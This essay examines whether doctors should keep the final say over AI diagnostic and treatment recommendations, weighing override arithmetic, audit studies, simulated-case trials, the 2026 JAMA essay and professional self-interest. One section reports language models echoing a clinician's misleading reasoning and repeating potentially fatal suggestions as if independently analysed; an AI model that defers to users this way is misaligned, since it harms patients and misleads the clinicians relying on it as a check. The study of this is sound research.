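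Part of this disagreement comes from the word "cause". A randomised trial can show that lithium causes an improvement without showing how. In evidence-based medicine, such results rank highly and reasoning about mechanisms ranks last, so the practice Popowicz describes depends less on knowing "why" than Kerasidou and Kerasidou's argument requires. The emphasis on causes comes from Kerasidou and Kerasidou. Popowicz judges a practice by whether it is good at finding the truth, and he allows that patients might have little need to defer to doctors if AI could one day fill all the roles he gives to doctors. Researchers can also run a trial comparing patients whose doctors used a piece of software with patients whose doctors did not. Such a trial could show that using the software causes better outcomes, even if its model contains only correlations.

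A forecast based on correlations becomes dangerous when someone uses it to choose a treatment. The computer scientist Rich Caruana and his colleagues described a model, trained on the records of pneumonia patients, that gave those with asthma a lower risk of death than other patients. It did so because hospitals usually sent people with both conditions straight to intensive care, where they did well. A doctor who used the model to decide whom to send home would have discharged some of the patients in most danger.

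London points out that the model's forecast was correct for patients who receive the usual care. It would be a mistake to read it as a forecast of what happens without that care. A clinician who knows why the asthma patients survived can catch this mistake, and in this case her knowledge gives her a good reason to overrule the score. She doesn't need to catch it for each patient, though. Once one person has understood the problem, the hospital can set a limit in advance by forbidding everyone to use the score that way.

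Causes may matter less for a diagnosis. If software identifies skin cancer from photographs more reliably than dermatologists do, its lack of information about why cells turn malignant gives a dermatologist no evidence that it is wrong about a particular mole.

### Trust without an explanation

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a fuller defence of systems whose workings nobody can follow. Their position, computational reliabilism, holds that a doctor is justified in believing a system's output if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if she can't see how it reached a particular result. Evidence of reliability includes tests against known cases, checks that results hold up when conditions change, the system's past successes and failures, and the expert knowledge used to build it.

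On this view, a doctor can't demand control merely because the system is opaque. Durán and Jongsma still give her a role, since they accept that a reliable output is not enough to justify acting on it. If a system reliably estimates that chemotherapy would give a patient four more months, somebody still has to decide whether four months of that kind are worth having. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of the argument compelling but concentrate on this gap between justified belief and justified action. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma write that their critics commonly worry about whether reliability can replace transparency and whether it is enough for trust.

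A system's reliability describes its performance across many patients. It gives a doctor good reason to believe the next output unless something, such as the broken leg, distinguishes this patient from those in the tests. So a doctor can accept everything Durán and Jongsma say about reliability and still override the system in a particular case.

Opacity makes it harder for a clinician to know when her own knowledge adds something to an AI system's recommendation. If she can see that a risk score leaves out kidney function, she knows that a blood test of kidney function is new information, but if she can't see which factors the system used, she has to guess. She can partly get around this by changing one input, running the system again and checking whether the recommendation changes. This only works for facts that the system accepts as inputs, and she is most worried about the facts it doesn't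 accept.

### When a hunch carries authority

Popowicz's account places authority in the practice of medicine. This implies that an individual doctor's hunch has authority only when it follows that practice.

In Advisory Board's *AI and physicians* (2026), Jolene Ackerson argues that intuition is "a clinical signal, not noise." Ackerson, a technology consultant at the affiliated firm Optum Advisory, used to work as a physician assistant in a neurological intensive care unit. She recalls several patients whose scans and coma scores showed no change. Each time something felt wrong to her, she acted on the feeling, and she believes that deferring to the data would have led to a different outcome.

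She may well have noticed something real. An experienced clinician can notice a change in a patient's breathing or colour before she can put it into words, and Popowicz accepts that medical practice depends on such tacit skill. But Ackerson describes only the occasions when the feeling proved right. To know whether the feeling predicted that a patient would get worse, we would also need to know how often she had it about patients who turned out to be fine, and how often patients got worse without it.

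Medical practice also has ways to check a hunch, such as examining the patient again, repeating the scan or calling a colleague. These steps usually take little time or money, and they turn the hunch into evidence that other people can assess. A hunch can therefore justify further investigation long before it justifies rejecting a recommended treatment. If the doctor and the system still disagree after that, she may have other duties to her patient.

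The same standard can favour a very junior doctor. Suppose she rejects a recommendation because the trials behind it excluded people over 75 and her patient is 88. On Popowicz's view, her objection carries medicine's authority because she is applying medicine's own rules about evidence, even though she lacks long experience and may have no feeling about the case. A professor's unexplained dislike of the same recommendation would not carry that authority.

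### The shrinking advantage

The claim that clinicians have evidence a system lacks was easy to accept when software took a dozen numbers from a form. Language models can now read the free text of a patient's notes, other models read scans, and many clinics use programs that record and transcribe consultations. If the woman in the discharge case tells her doctor that she can't get her tablets while a program is transcribing the conversation, the system can receive that fact as soon as the doctor does. Knowledge of published medical science gives clinicians even less of an advantage, because a language model's training text includes a great deal of it and a busy doctor can't keep up with all the new research.

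Software may also question patients directly. According to Advisory Board, the August essay in *JAMA* cites a study in which a conversational system from Google was significantly better than physicians at eliciting complaints, reviewing symptoms and taking a medical history. Google first tested the system in typed conversations with actors playing patients, so the result may not carry over to frightened patients in a clinic. If it does, doctors will lose much of their exclusive access to what patients can tell them.

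An AI system can sometimes draw on more of a patient's history than her doctor can. A patient with a long illness may have thousands of pages of notes, which a model can process in minutes but her doctor has no time to read. If having relevant evidence that the system lacks entitles a doctor to overrule it, the same reasoning will sometimes favour the system. When each has evidence the other lacks, the argument for control depends on whose evidence matters more.

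Physical examination may still give clinicians knowledge that an AI system lacks. A surgeon who presses on an abdomen feels how the muscles tighten. She can type "tender, guarding on the right" into the system, but that phrase conveys only part of what she felt. It is hard to say how much the rest improves decisions. Cameras and sensors may capture some of what an examination reveals, such as the way a patient walks, although someone still has to decide to examine the patient.

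Things that patients say in confidence are harder to include in an AI system's data. A woman may tell her doctor that her husband hits her and ask him not to write it down, because her husband reads her medical record online. More data collection wouldn't capture this unless it overrode her wishes. The doctor can't enter it into the system without breaking his promise, so if it bears on whether she should go home today, he may have to override the AI's recommendation without recording why. Doctors won't always be the ones with the confidential information, since some patients may find it easier to admit to a machine how much they drink.

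Some values can't be in any record because the patient hasn't formed them yet. Popowicz gives the example of someone deciding whether to take a treatment that will lower her quality of life but probably give her more time with her family. She may have no settled answer until she has talked it through. *Artificial intelligence, epistemic authority, and emerging risks in veterinary clinical decision-making* (Eryol, 2026) describes the "deliberative" model of the doctor's role, in which the physician discusses a patient's health-related values with her and helps shape the decision in their light. Ezekiel Emanuel, who helped develop that model, also co-wrote the *JAMA* essay predicting that AI alone will outperform doctors who work with it.

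A doctor who has talked with a patient about her values knows something that no one could have looked up beforehand, but people other than doctors can have this knowledge too. Brown (2025), in *Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy*, observes that relatives can help patients see what a medical decision would mean for their values in ways that clinical experts cannot, because they know the patient and what she is likely to care about. A chatbot can also hold a long conversation about values, but it is an open question, as it is with doctors, whether it would help a patient form her own view or steer her towards a particular one. A doctor who meets the patient for ten minutes and never asks what she wants has no claim to control on this ground.

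## Whether clinicians' knowledge improves on the AI's recommendation

Suppose an AI system's recommendation is right with probability *a*. A clinician who has the final say corrects a share *c* of the wrong recommendations, and she spoils a share *d* of the right ones by replacing them with something worse. Her supervision changes the accuracy of the decisions by

(1 − a)c − ad

The first term counts the errors she removes and the second counts the errors she adds.

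Suppose a clinician catches half of the system's errors (c = 0.5) and wrongly overrides 3 percent of its correct recommendations (d = 0.03). If the system is right 80 percent of the time, then in every 1,000 patients she corrects 100 of its 200 errors and spoils 24 of its 800 correct recommendations, which raises accuracy by 7.6 percentage points. If the system is right 95 percent of the time, she corrects 25 of its 50 errors and spoils 28 or 29 of its 950 correct recommendations, which lowers accuracy by 0.35 points. Her skill is the same in both cases, but the more accurate system makes fewer errors for her to correct and more correct recommendations that she might override.

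Supervision improves accuracy when c/d is greater than a/(1 − a), the odds that the system is right. This clinician breaks even with a system that is right about 94.3 percent of the time. To improve on one that is right 99 percent of the time, she must spoil no more than about one in 200 of its correct recommendations.

The formula does not include the clinician's accuracy when she works alone. A clinician who is less accurate alone than the system can still improve its decisions if she can tell which recommendations to change. Cases where she and the system agree don't affect the result either, because her final say changes nothing in them. A clinician who accepts every recommendation has c = 0 and d = 0, so she does not improve the system's decisions.

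Weighting mistakes by harm can reverse these answers, as it did for the doctor who saw too many exceptions. With the 95 percent system, the clinician does more good than harm if the average error she corrects is more than 1.14 times as harmful as her average needless override. With the 80 percent system, she prevents 100 errors and causes 24, but she does more harm than good if her average needless override is more than about 4.2 times as harmful as the average error she corrects. That could happen if most of the errors she catches are unnecessary blood tests and some of her needless overrides stop a drug that prevents strokes.

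The values of *c* and *d* will also change as systems improve. The remaining errors may be obscure ones that a doctor is less likely to catch, and she may get worse at catching errors of any kind if she rarely has to.

### Physicians' decisions about bleeding patients

Measuring *c* and *d* requires a record of what the system recommended, what the doctor did and what turned out to be right. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) ask the more basic question of whether physicians' decisions contain any information about the outcome that is missing from the recorded data.

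Comparing a doctor's accuracy with an algorithm's doesn't show whether the doctor's knowledge could improve on the algorithm's recommendation. In an example from the paper, an outcome depends on two factors. The algorithm has data on only one and uses it precisely. The expert can observe both but notices only whether each is high or low. She can be less accurate than the algorithm overall, but her predictions still contain information about the second factor that no algorithm could extract from data on the first.

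The test looks for this extra information in four steps:

1. Pair up patients whose recorded features are the same.
2. Note what the physician decided for each patient and what then happened to them.
3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two decisions, and count how many decisions in the resulting data set are wrong.
4. Repeat the shuffling many times, and check how often a shuffled data set fits the outcomes as well as the real decisions do.

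If physicians used only the recorded features, chance would determine which of two patients with identical recorded features received which decision, and the real data would look like the shuffled data. If the real decisions fit the outcomes better than nearly all the shuffled ones, the physicians were using unrecorded information.

The physician might see ten such pairs, each with one patient who needs hospital treatment and one who doesn't, and admit one patient from each pair and send the other home. If she were guessing, she would have a 50 percent chance of admitting the right patient in each pair. Of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of right and wrong guesses, ten contain exactly nine right guesses and one contains ten, so the probability of choosing the right patient in at least nine pairs is 11/1024, or about 1 percent.

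Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with acute bleeding in the stomach or gut between 2014 and 2018. Doctors commonly assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for nine characteristics such as blood pressure, haemoglobin and fainting. Guidelines suggest that patients with a score of 0 or 1 can safely go home. The researchers treated admission as a prediction of an adverse outcome. They counted an outcome as adverse if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and was readmitted within 30 days.

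They found 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine characteristics. In most pairs, swapping the two patients' decisions made no difference, because both had received the same decision or had the same outcome. Swapping made the decisions fit the outcomes worse in 42 pairs and better in two. So when the physicians treated two apparently identical patients differently and the outcomes also differed, they had admitted the right one 42 times out of 44. The probability of doing that well by chance is less than one in ten billion. The result doesn't depend on how much worse it is to send a sick patient home than to admit a healthy one, because each of the 42 swaps would have done both.

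The physicians may have known, for example, whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score doesn't account for blood thinners, and the record of a patient who has had little contact with the health system may not list them either.

Yet the physicians' decisions were no more accurate than simple rules based on the score:

| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Admitted, of patients with an adverse outcome | Sent home, of patients without one |
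|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians decide | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

About 42 percent of the patients had an adverse outcome, so in every 1,000 patients the physicians wrongly sent home about 4 and needlessly admitted about 440. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 2 would have wrongly sent home about 13 and needlessly admitted about 330. The physicians' caution therefore spared about 8 patients a wrong discharge but led to about 110 extra admissions. That is worthwhile only if a wrong discharge is at least 13 times as bad as an unnecessary admission, a rough figure because the percentages are rounded. A wrong discharge is clearly that bad if the patient dies at home, but this is less clear if she comes back a week later and recovers.

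To improve on the best algorithm that anyone could build from the recorded data, a doctor therefore needs information that the data lack, but having it isn't enough. A doctor may know something important about one patient in twenty and still admit so many of the others out of caution that the score alone would have done better. The test also shows only that doctors' decisions contain useful information on average, and doesn't identify the patients for whom a doctor should override the score.

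Two features of the study limit what it shows about present-day AI. The score uses only nine inputs, whereas a language model that read the whole record would find the blood thinners if anyone had written them down. Also, admission may partly cause the outcome it is supposed to predict, since only patients in hospital can have the urgent procedures that count as adverse outcomes. This would make the physicians seem more perceptive than they were. Alur and colleagues say a related problem is smaller because a specialist, not the emergency physician, usually decides on those procedures. But they list the effect of decisions on outcomes as something their method leaves out.

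The follow-up paper, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024), used the same 3,617 patients, so it is not independent confirmation. The researchers sorted 2,893 of them into 669 groups, each containing patients with identical inputs. Most groups held only a handful of patients, too few to show where a physician's opinion was most useful. When the researchers grouped patients by total score instead, the physicians' decisions were still informative at most scores, including those just above and below 2.

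They then compared the physicians with a family of simple algorithms, decision trees with at most three questions about a patient. The physicians' decisions added information to all of these. The method also sorted the patients into seven groups within which no such tree could usefully distinguish one patient from another. A hospital could use groups like these to give physicians the final say only over patients for whom they correct many errors relative to the good recommendations they overturn, and follow the score for the rest.

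### Written and simulated cases

*From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) summarises a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 92 practising physicians answered open-ended questions about how to manage cases, such as which tests and treatments to choose when the facts were uncertain. Expert graders gave higher marks to physicians who used GPT-4 with their usual resources than to those who used only the usual resources, though the physicians using GPT-4 took longer over each case. GPT-4 alone scored about as well as the physicians who used it, with no statistically significant difference.

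This trial gives little support to the idea that clinicians' knowledge improves on the AI's output, though it doesn't show that clinicians made the output worse. A difference too small for the trial to detect could still matter to patients. An earlier trial by Goh's group found that access to a language model did not significantly improve physicians' clinical reasoning.

Part of the explanation may be how physicians use these tools. Rahdari and colleagues watched 12 clinicians work through complex written cases with a language model. The clinicians readily typed in a lot of detail, but then skimmed the answer for confirmation of what they already thought and moved on. They engaged more deeply when the researchers gave the model the role of a specialist who needed a formal clinical note. If many physicians skim this way, a trial of doctors with AI partly measures how they consult it, and better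 tool design could improve the result.

The pattern in the GPT-4 trial is common. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone, or whichever of the two was better by itself. If clinicians regularly caught the AI's errors and left its good advice alone, the teams should have outperformed the AI.

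Two studies from 2026 show how well the newer systems do without help. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues built MIRA, a program based on a language model (*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, 2026). MIRA can question a patient by chat, order tests, diagnose and prescribe treatment inside a simulated hospital record system. The cases came from real emergency patients, each with one of eight conditions, including appendicitis, pneumonia and pancreatic cancer. A second language model played the patient and answered only from the history in the original notes.

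The AI system MIRA and two groups of physicians diagnosed the same 311 cases under the same conditions. MIRA was correct in 87.8 percent of them, four board-certified physicians in 78.1 percent, and a group of four residents and two board-certified physicians in 71.1 percent. The gap between MIRA and the board-certified physicians was widest for pancreatitis (95.2 against 78.6 percent) and absent for pancreatic cancer. The Next Web reports that MIRA ordered roughly twice as many tests as the doctors, which can inflate an accuracy score. The underlying models were about two years old, so newer ones might do better.

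The other study used 76 real cases from an emergency department in Boston. According to Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?*, Peter Brodeur and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1-preview model the kind of notes a nurse writes when a patient arrives. The model reached the exact diagnosis or a very close one 67 percent of the time, compared with 55 and 50 percent for two attending doctors.

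In both studies, the doctors and the AI worked from the same written findings, which somebody had recorded after examining or questioning a real patient. That is a fair way to compare their reasoning, but it removes the advantage clinicians say they have. Nobody in the MIRA simulation could notice that a patient looked grey or winced when she sat up, unless the original notes mentioned it. The figures are evidence that *a* is high and still rising for cases like these, but they give little indication of how many errors a doctor at the bedside would correct.

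### When the clinician's opinion shapes the AI's answer

The override formula assumes that the AI gives its recommendation before the clinician does anything. But a doctor using a language model often tells it her own opinion first. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how this affects the model's answers by testing 21 versions of eight language models on 61 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

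Each model first worked on a case alone. It then received the same case with an expert clinician's reasoning, which included the correct diagnosis among several possibilities, and an instruction to do its own analysis. This raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, and every model improved. In a third condition, the clinician's reasoning left out the correct diagnosis, and the share fell by an average of 5.4 points. GPT-4o, an older model, lost 29.8 points, while the most resistant versions of Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed.

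The expert's list contained the correct diagnosis, and a model could gain simply by copying it, so the 20.4 points may not measure the value of a clinician's knowledge. Lopez and colleagues say that copying is hard to separate from better reasoning. The models were also more likely to put the correct diagnosis first after seeing the expert's list. That takes more than copying the whole list, though the expert's arguments may have pointed to the answer.

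The misleading clinician also proposed next steps that could harm the patient, and other clinicians rated how serious the harm might be. GPT-4o repeated 77.8 percent of the suggestions that could have led to death. A version of GPT-5 set to reason at length repeated 25.9 percent, and a version of Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11.1 percent. These were simulations, but a real doctor could suggest something unwise, see the model include it in what looks like an independent analysis, and take this as confirmation. Her final say would then not protect the patient, because the analysis she is relying on to check her idea only repeats it.

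The researchers avoided some of this by running each model 20 times on the same case and keeping only the suggestions that appeared in more than half of the runs. On average, this cut the repetition of potentially fatal suggestions from 32.1 to 5.3 percent. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure also helped. The three models tested this way recovered the accuracy they had lost to misleading reasoning and kept the benefit of expert reasoning.

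Lopez and colleagues tested the effect of clinicians' diagnoses and plans, so their findings are no reason to withhold facts about the patient, such as the missing tablets in the discharge example. A doctor who wants a second opinion has reason to enter the facts about the patient at the start and withhold her own diagnosis until she has the model's answer.

### The argument that supervision will worsen care

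The August 2026 essay in *JAMA* turns results like these into a case against keeping a doctor in charge. Its title is *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, and its authors are Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health adviser, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue as follows:

1. Language models already rival or outperform physicians at five mental tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.
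2. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving quickly while physicians who rely on it may lose skill.
3. When AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it is also better than humans and AI together.

They conclude that physicians who supervise AI to correct its errors are likely to make its performance worse. Owens quotes their forecast that superior autonomous AI will probably be ready "in some, maybe many, workflows by 2030". Epocrates quotes their closing remark that this is "unsettling but seems probable".

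The essay bases its claim about humans and AI working together on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. According to Medical Economics, combining the two improved results where humans alone did better than the AI, but adding a human made results significantly worse where the AI alone did better. Part of the proposed explanation is "algorithm aversion", people's tendency to distrust a machine's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. About three-quarters of the studies on the subject have found this aversion, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. In the formula, a doctor with this aversion has a high *d*.

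The arithmetic gives some reason to expect this pattern, since a more accurate system makes fewer errors for a clinician to correct and gives her more correct recommendations to override by mistake. But the pattern doesn't have to hold. A doctor who is right 70 percent of the time on her own could still raise an 80 percent system to 87.6 percent if she used her final say as the clinician in the first example did. An average over many experiments shows that people often fail to do this, though some of them may have had no information that the AI lacked.

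Chess has been offered as a parallel to medicine. By 2017, computers playing alone had surpassed the best teams of humans and computers. But a chess player and her computer have the same information about the board, whereas emergency physicians treating bleeding patients knew things that were not included in the score. This private knowledge influenced their decisions, even though the score alone was arguably more accurate. Whether medicine will follow chess depends on how much of what doctors learn about a patient will also be available to the computer.

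Some of the other evidence compares AI with doctors working under unusual restrictions. On 56 difficult cases, Microsoft's diagnostic system reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians who could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In another study, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9 percent of a subset of 302. A hospital doctor with a puzzling patient would normally ask a specialist. These results are still impressive, but they compare AI with doctors working alone, which no one in the dispute recommends as the best care available.

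The essay acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from simulations. It also mentions a few studies since 2024 in which physicians matched or exceeded AI, including on cases with atypical features. One would expect a doctor's override to be most useful in atypical cases, since the patterns of past cases may be misleading there.

Two of the four authors have a commercial interest in the essay's conclusion. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai, OpenAI and other AI companies. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, Curai treats patients online with AI and keeps a medical team for prescriptions and complicated cases, so even a company that stands to gain from autonomous AI uses doctors where it expects to need them. The authors' interests are a reason for care with the parts of the essay that depend on their judgement, such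 as which studies to emphasise and how soon the transition will come, but they don't make the arithmetic or the cited experiments wrong.

Not every physician rejected the argument. Vinay Prasad, an oncologist and frequent critic of medical evidence, calls it "absolutely possible" that a doctor with AI will do worse than AI alone, and is surprised that anyone would disagree. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, appealed to what physicians offer besides accuracy. He also objected, TecnoAndroid reports, that many of the studies were unblinded simulations and that not all of them support the thesis. Emanuel answered that less than four years have passed since ChatGPT appeared and that the prediction concerns the next four.

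### Evidence from real patients

Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, accepts that AI will often outperform doctors who work from a prepared set of facts, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. But he objects that real patients don't arrive with their facts prepared, because they usually don't know which details are important. He cites a 2026 Oxford study by Bean in which AI did much worse at diagnosis when laypeople described the case than when it received the written case.

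In a reply that Wachter (2026) published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Emanuel and Baker-Butler point out that the people in the Oxford study were passing on somebody else's case and were not ill themselves. One of them turned "the worst headache" of the patient's life into "a bad headache". Emanuel and Baker-Butler argue that a patient having the worst headache of their life would have said so. This is a fair criticism, but we can still only guess what real patients would have typed, and people with heart attacks do sometimes complain of indigestion.

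They also cite the study of Google's conversational system, AMIE. Physicians who judged 159 simulated consultations rated its questioning about the patient's complaint favourably 97 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for human doctors. But the actors who played the patients had learned the case's symptoms, so they were less likely than real patients to leave out an important one or stray off topic.

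For those who doubt that clinicians improve on the AI's recommendations, the best evidence is a study by Zeltzer of 461 visits. An AI system questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended treatment. A physician with access to the AI's recommendations then saw the patient and made recommendations of their own. The physicians' recommendations were worse than the AI's. The study comes close to the comparison that matters, because the physicians could learn more from real patients and change the AI's advice. On these cases, whatever the physicians learned did not make up for the good advice they discarded or never looked at.

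Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* criticises what appears to be the same study. The visits mostly involved simple respiratory and urinary complaints and took place by video or chat, so the physicians could not examine patients by touch. The AI gave no answer about a fifth of the time, and those patients still needed a doctor. This suggests dividing the work so that the AI handles the cases it can answer with high confidence and doctors handle the rest. The study compared recommendations but did not track patients' outcomes.

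A few trials have measured something closer to patients' health. In a 2023 randomised trial that the *JAMA* essay cites, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with the help of a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose physicians adjusted the dose in the standard way. Setting an insulin dose depends mostly on blood sugar readings, which patients can report to a machine as easily as to a doctor, so the doctor has little private knowledge to add. But the trial compared the AI with standard care, not with a physician who checked each of the AI's adjustments, and part of the AI's advantage may be that it was available every day.

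The Kenyan trial had a less encouraging result. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports the trial, which randomised groups instead of individual patients. It describes Kenya as a country with few doctors, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma often provide primary care. According to Ranji's (2026) reply to the *JAMA* essay, *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, the AI tool improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect treatment failure, the main clinical outcome.

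This trial tested whether AI helps clinicians, so it can't settle whether clinicians improve on the AI's recommendations. Perhaps the tool's advice made no difference to these patients, many of whom may have had illnesses that get better anyway. Or perhaps the advice was good and the clinicians didn't act on it, which would support Emanuel's side. A group of patients treated by AI alone would have helped distinguish these explanations.

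Ranji uses the trial to raise a wider problem with measuring quality by processes, such as whether a clinician ordered the recommended test, rather than outcomes, such as whether the patient recovered. Decades of efforts to improve hospitals have shown that better processes don't always lead to better outcomes. Most of the evidence that AI outperforms physicians concerns processes like taking a history, naming a diagnosis and following a guideline. Before AI replaces clinicians, whether they work alone or with AI, he wants comparisons in real practice that measure outcomes, patients' experience, safety and unintended effects.

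His demand is reasonable, but it applies equally to supervision. No study discussed here shows that patients live longer or recover more often because a physician reviews a modern AI system's recommendations. As epocrates notes, regulation and liability assume a supervising human, so it is hard to run the trial of unsupervised AI that critics of the *JAMA* essay ask for. This gives defenders of the final say an advantage unrelated to performance.

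Researchers may be able to test whether a doctor's judgment improves on the system's recommendations without removing the doctor. Her final say affects a patient only when she and the system disagree, so a trial could leave every other decision alone. When they disagreed and both options fell within accepted practice, the researchers would randomly assign consenting patients to one option or the other and compare how the two groups fared. The trial would have to exclude cases in which the doctor thought the system's recommendation was dangerous, because no ethics committee would allow random assignment there, so it would miss the cases in which an override can prevent the most harm.

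## Professional norms, autonomy and accountability as reasons for control

If clinicians who review an AI system's recommendations don't reliably improve them, doctors who want the final say need a reason that doesn't depend on knowing better than the system. Many appeal to their professional role. Some cite autonomy, arguing that a doctor must be free to use her own judgement, while others cite accountability, arguing that someone has to answer for what happens to the patient.

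### Three meanings of autonomy

Doctors use the word "autonomy" to mean a power of the whole profession, an individual doctor's freedom in her work, or her freedom of conscience.

Doctors regulate themselves collectively, through professional bodies that set standards of practice and help to discipline doctors who break them. In its *Declaration of Madrid on Professionally-led Regulation* (2019), the World Medical Association claims "a central role" for the profession in regulating its members' conduct. *The revised International Code of Medical Ethics* (2024), an article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, treats the association's ethical code as an example of such self-regulation. The association spent four years revising the code and adopted the new version unanimously.

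Professional autonomy belongs to the individual doctor, and it can conflict with collective self-regulation. When a medical society adopts a treatment standard, the profession limits what its own members may do. Radiologists' societies could likewise require members to accept software's readings of a certain class of X-rays. Each radiologist would then lose some autonomy, even though the profession would still be regulating itself.

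The right to refuse on grounds of conscience protects the doctor as a person. Under the World Medical Association's *International Code of Medical Ethics* (2022), she may refuse to provide a lawful treatment only if her refusal doesn't harm the patient, discriminate against him or endanger his health. She must also tell him at once that he can consult someone else. Funer and Wiesing expect AI not to affect this freedom. Even a doctor who objected to medical AI on principle would gain little control from it, because she could withdraw from a treatment but not decide what the patient receives instead.

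### Seven components of a doctor's autonomy

Schulz and Harrison divide physician autonomy into seven components. Grosser and colleagues used this model for the interviews in *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* and collected examples of how AI might affect most of the components. They give none for accepting patients or for earnings, so the examples below for those two are hypothetical.

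| Component | An ordinary limit | A possible effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting patients | Rules that assign patients by area or insurance | Software decides which patients she sees |
| Diagnosis and treatment | Clinical protocols, caps on prescribing costs | She relies on the system and loses expertise |
| Evaluation of care | Peer review, audits | A hospital uses AI to audit her past decisions |
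| Other professionals | Limits on directing other staff | She loses authority over other clinicians |
| Specialty and place of practice | Restrictions on training or on the market | AI replaces a specialty |
| Earnings | Fee schedules, salaries | Insurers pay less for work that software does |
| Nature and volume of tasks | Management hierarchies, contracts | She spends time entering data and correcting errors |

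The final say over a recommendation falls under the second component, diagnosis and treatment. A hospital could guarantee doctors that final say and still use software to audit their work, fill their days with data entry and cut their pay. When a doctors' association defends "autonomy", it may therefore be defending patients' interests or doctors' working conditions. Control over earnings is the clearest example of the latter, because a doctor has good reason to want it but it gives her patient no reason to want her in charge of his treatment.

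### Expertise, status and income

Sociologists have long suspected that doctors defend their own interests in the name of their patients' interests. In *Profession of Medicine* (1970), Eliot Freidson argued that a profession differs from other skilled occupations because it controls its own work. Nurses also trained for years, but they took orders from doctors, who took orders from no other occupation. In his account, the state grants doctors this control because they persuade it that laypeople can't judge medical work and that doctors will police one another. Freidson doubted that they did, since a doctor who thought badly of a colleague's work often did no more than stop sending him patients.

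Freidson accepted that doctors have real expertise, but he objected when they used it to claim authority over questions that expertise can't settle. He also described a "clinical mentality" in which practising doctors come to trust their own first-hand experience over book knowledge and stress how uncertain and particular each case is. The Ghent physicians' remark that no two consultations are alike fits this description.

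Paul Starr's history *The Social Transformation of American Medicine* (1982) explains how American doctors gained this authority and turned it into high incomes and control over the conditions of their work. In the nineteenth century, many of them were poor and had little standing. Starr holds that people obey a doctor partly because they believe she is competent (legitimacy) and partly because they would suffer if they didn't (dependence). Scientific advances strengthened the belief in doctors' competence, and patients became more dependent as institutions began to require a doctor's signature for a drug, a hospital bed or an insurance payment.

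AI could weaken doctors' legitimacy while leaving patients dependent on them. A patient who trusts a chatbot's diagnosis more than her doctor's will still need the doctor's signature to get antibiotics. Someone who shares Freidson's suspicion would see the demand for the final say as an attempt to keep that signature valuable after patients' trust in doctors' judgment has weakened.

Medical associations have mixed purposes. The World Medical Association's *Resolution on the Independence of National Medical Associations* (2011) describes them as negotiating for physicians, "sometimes as a trade union or regulatory body". Doctors also worry about self-interest in their profession. In *Will artificial intelligence undermine the profession of medicine?*, Wartman and Densen (2024) count it among the threats to professionalism, along with power, prestige and profit. Most of the seven German physicians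 interviewed by Grosser and colleagues expected AI to have no meaningful effect on their income, and all seven still wanted doctors to decide. This is weak evidence against a financial motive, because people don't always admit to having one.

If clinicians demand control out of self-interest, that is a reason to ask whether patients would gain anything from each demand. It wouldn't make the argument for control wrong, just as Vinod Khosla's investments don't make the *JAMA* essay he co-wrote wrong.

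### The dispute over "cookbook medicine"

Doctors had a similar argument in the 1990s about clinical guidelines, which recommend how to treat a given condition based on published research. Critics called this "cookbook medicine". They objected that patients in everyday practice differ from those in trials, and that managers and insurers would turn the advice into orders.

David Sackett and colleagues, leading advocates of evidence-based medicine, replied in the *BMJ* in 1996 that nobody should practise from a cookbook. They wrote that research can inform a doctor's expertise but can't replace it, because the doctor has to decide whether the research applies to the patient. This reply gave doctors a role, but a doctor who departed from a guideline now needed a reason connected with the patient.

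Evidence against the critics had already begun to appear. In 1993 Jeremy Grimshaw and Ian Russell reviewed 59 evaluations of guidelines in *The Lancet*. All but four found that care came closer to the recommendations after doctors received them. Only 11 measured patients' outcomes, and nine of those found an improvement. So limiting doctors' discretion often helped, though there was much less evidence on outcomes than on process, as is still the case for AI.

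One episode in the dispute fits Freidson's suspicion. In 1994 a US government agency published a guideline on acute low back pain that found little support for surgery in most cases. Back surgeons lobbied against the agency, Congress cut its budget, and it soon stopped producing guidelines. The surgeons may have sincerely disagreed with the panel's reading of the research, but they also earned their living from these operations.

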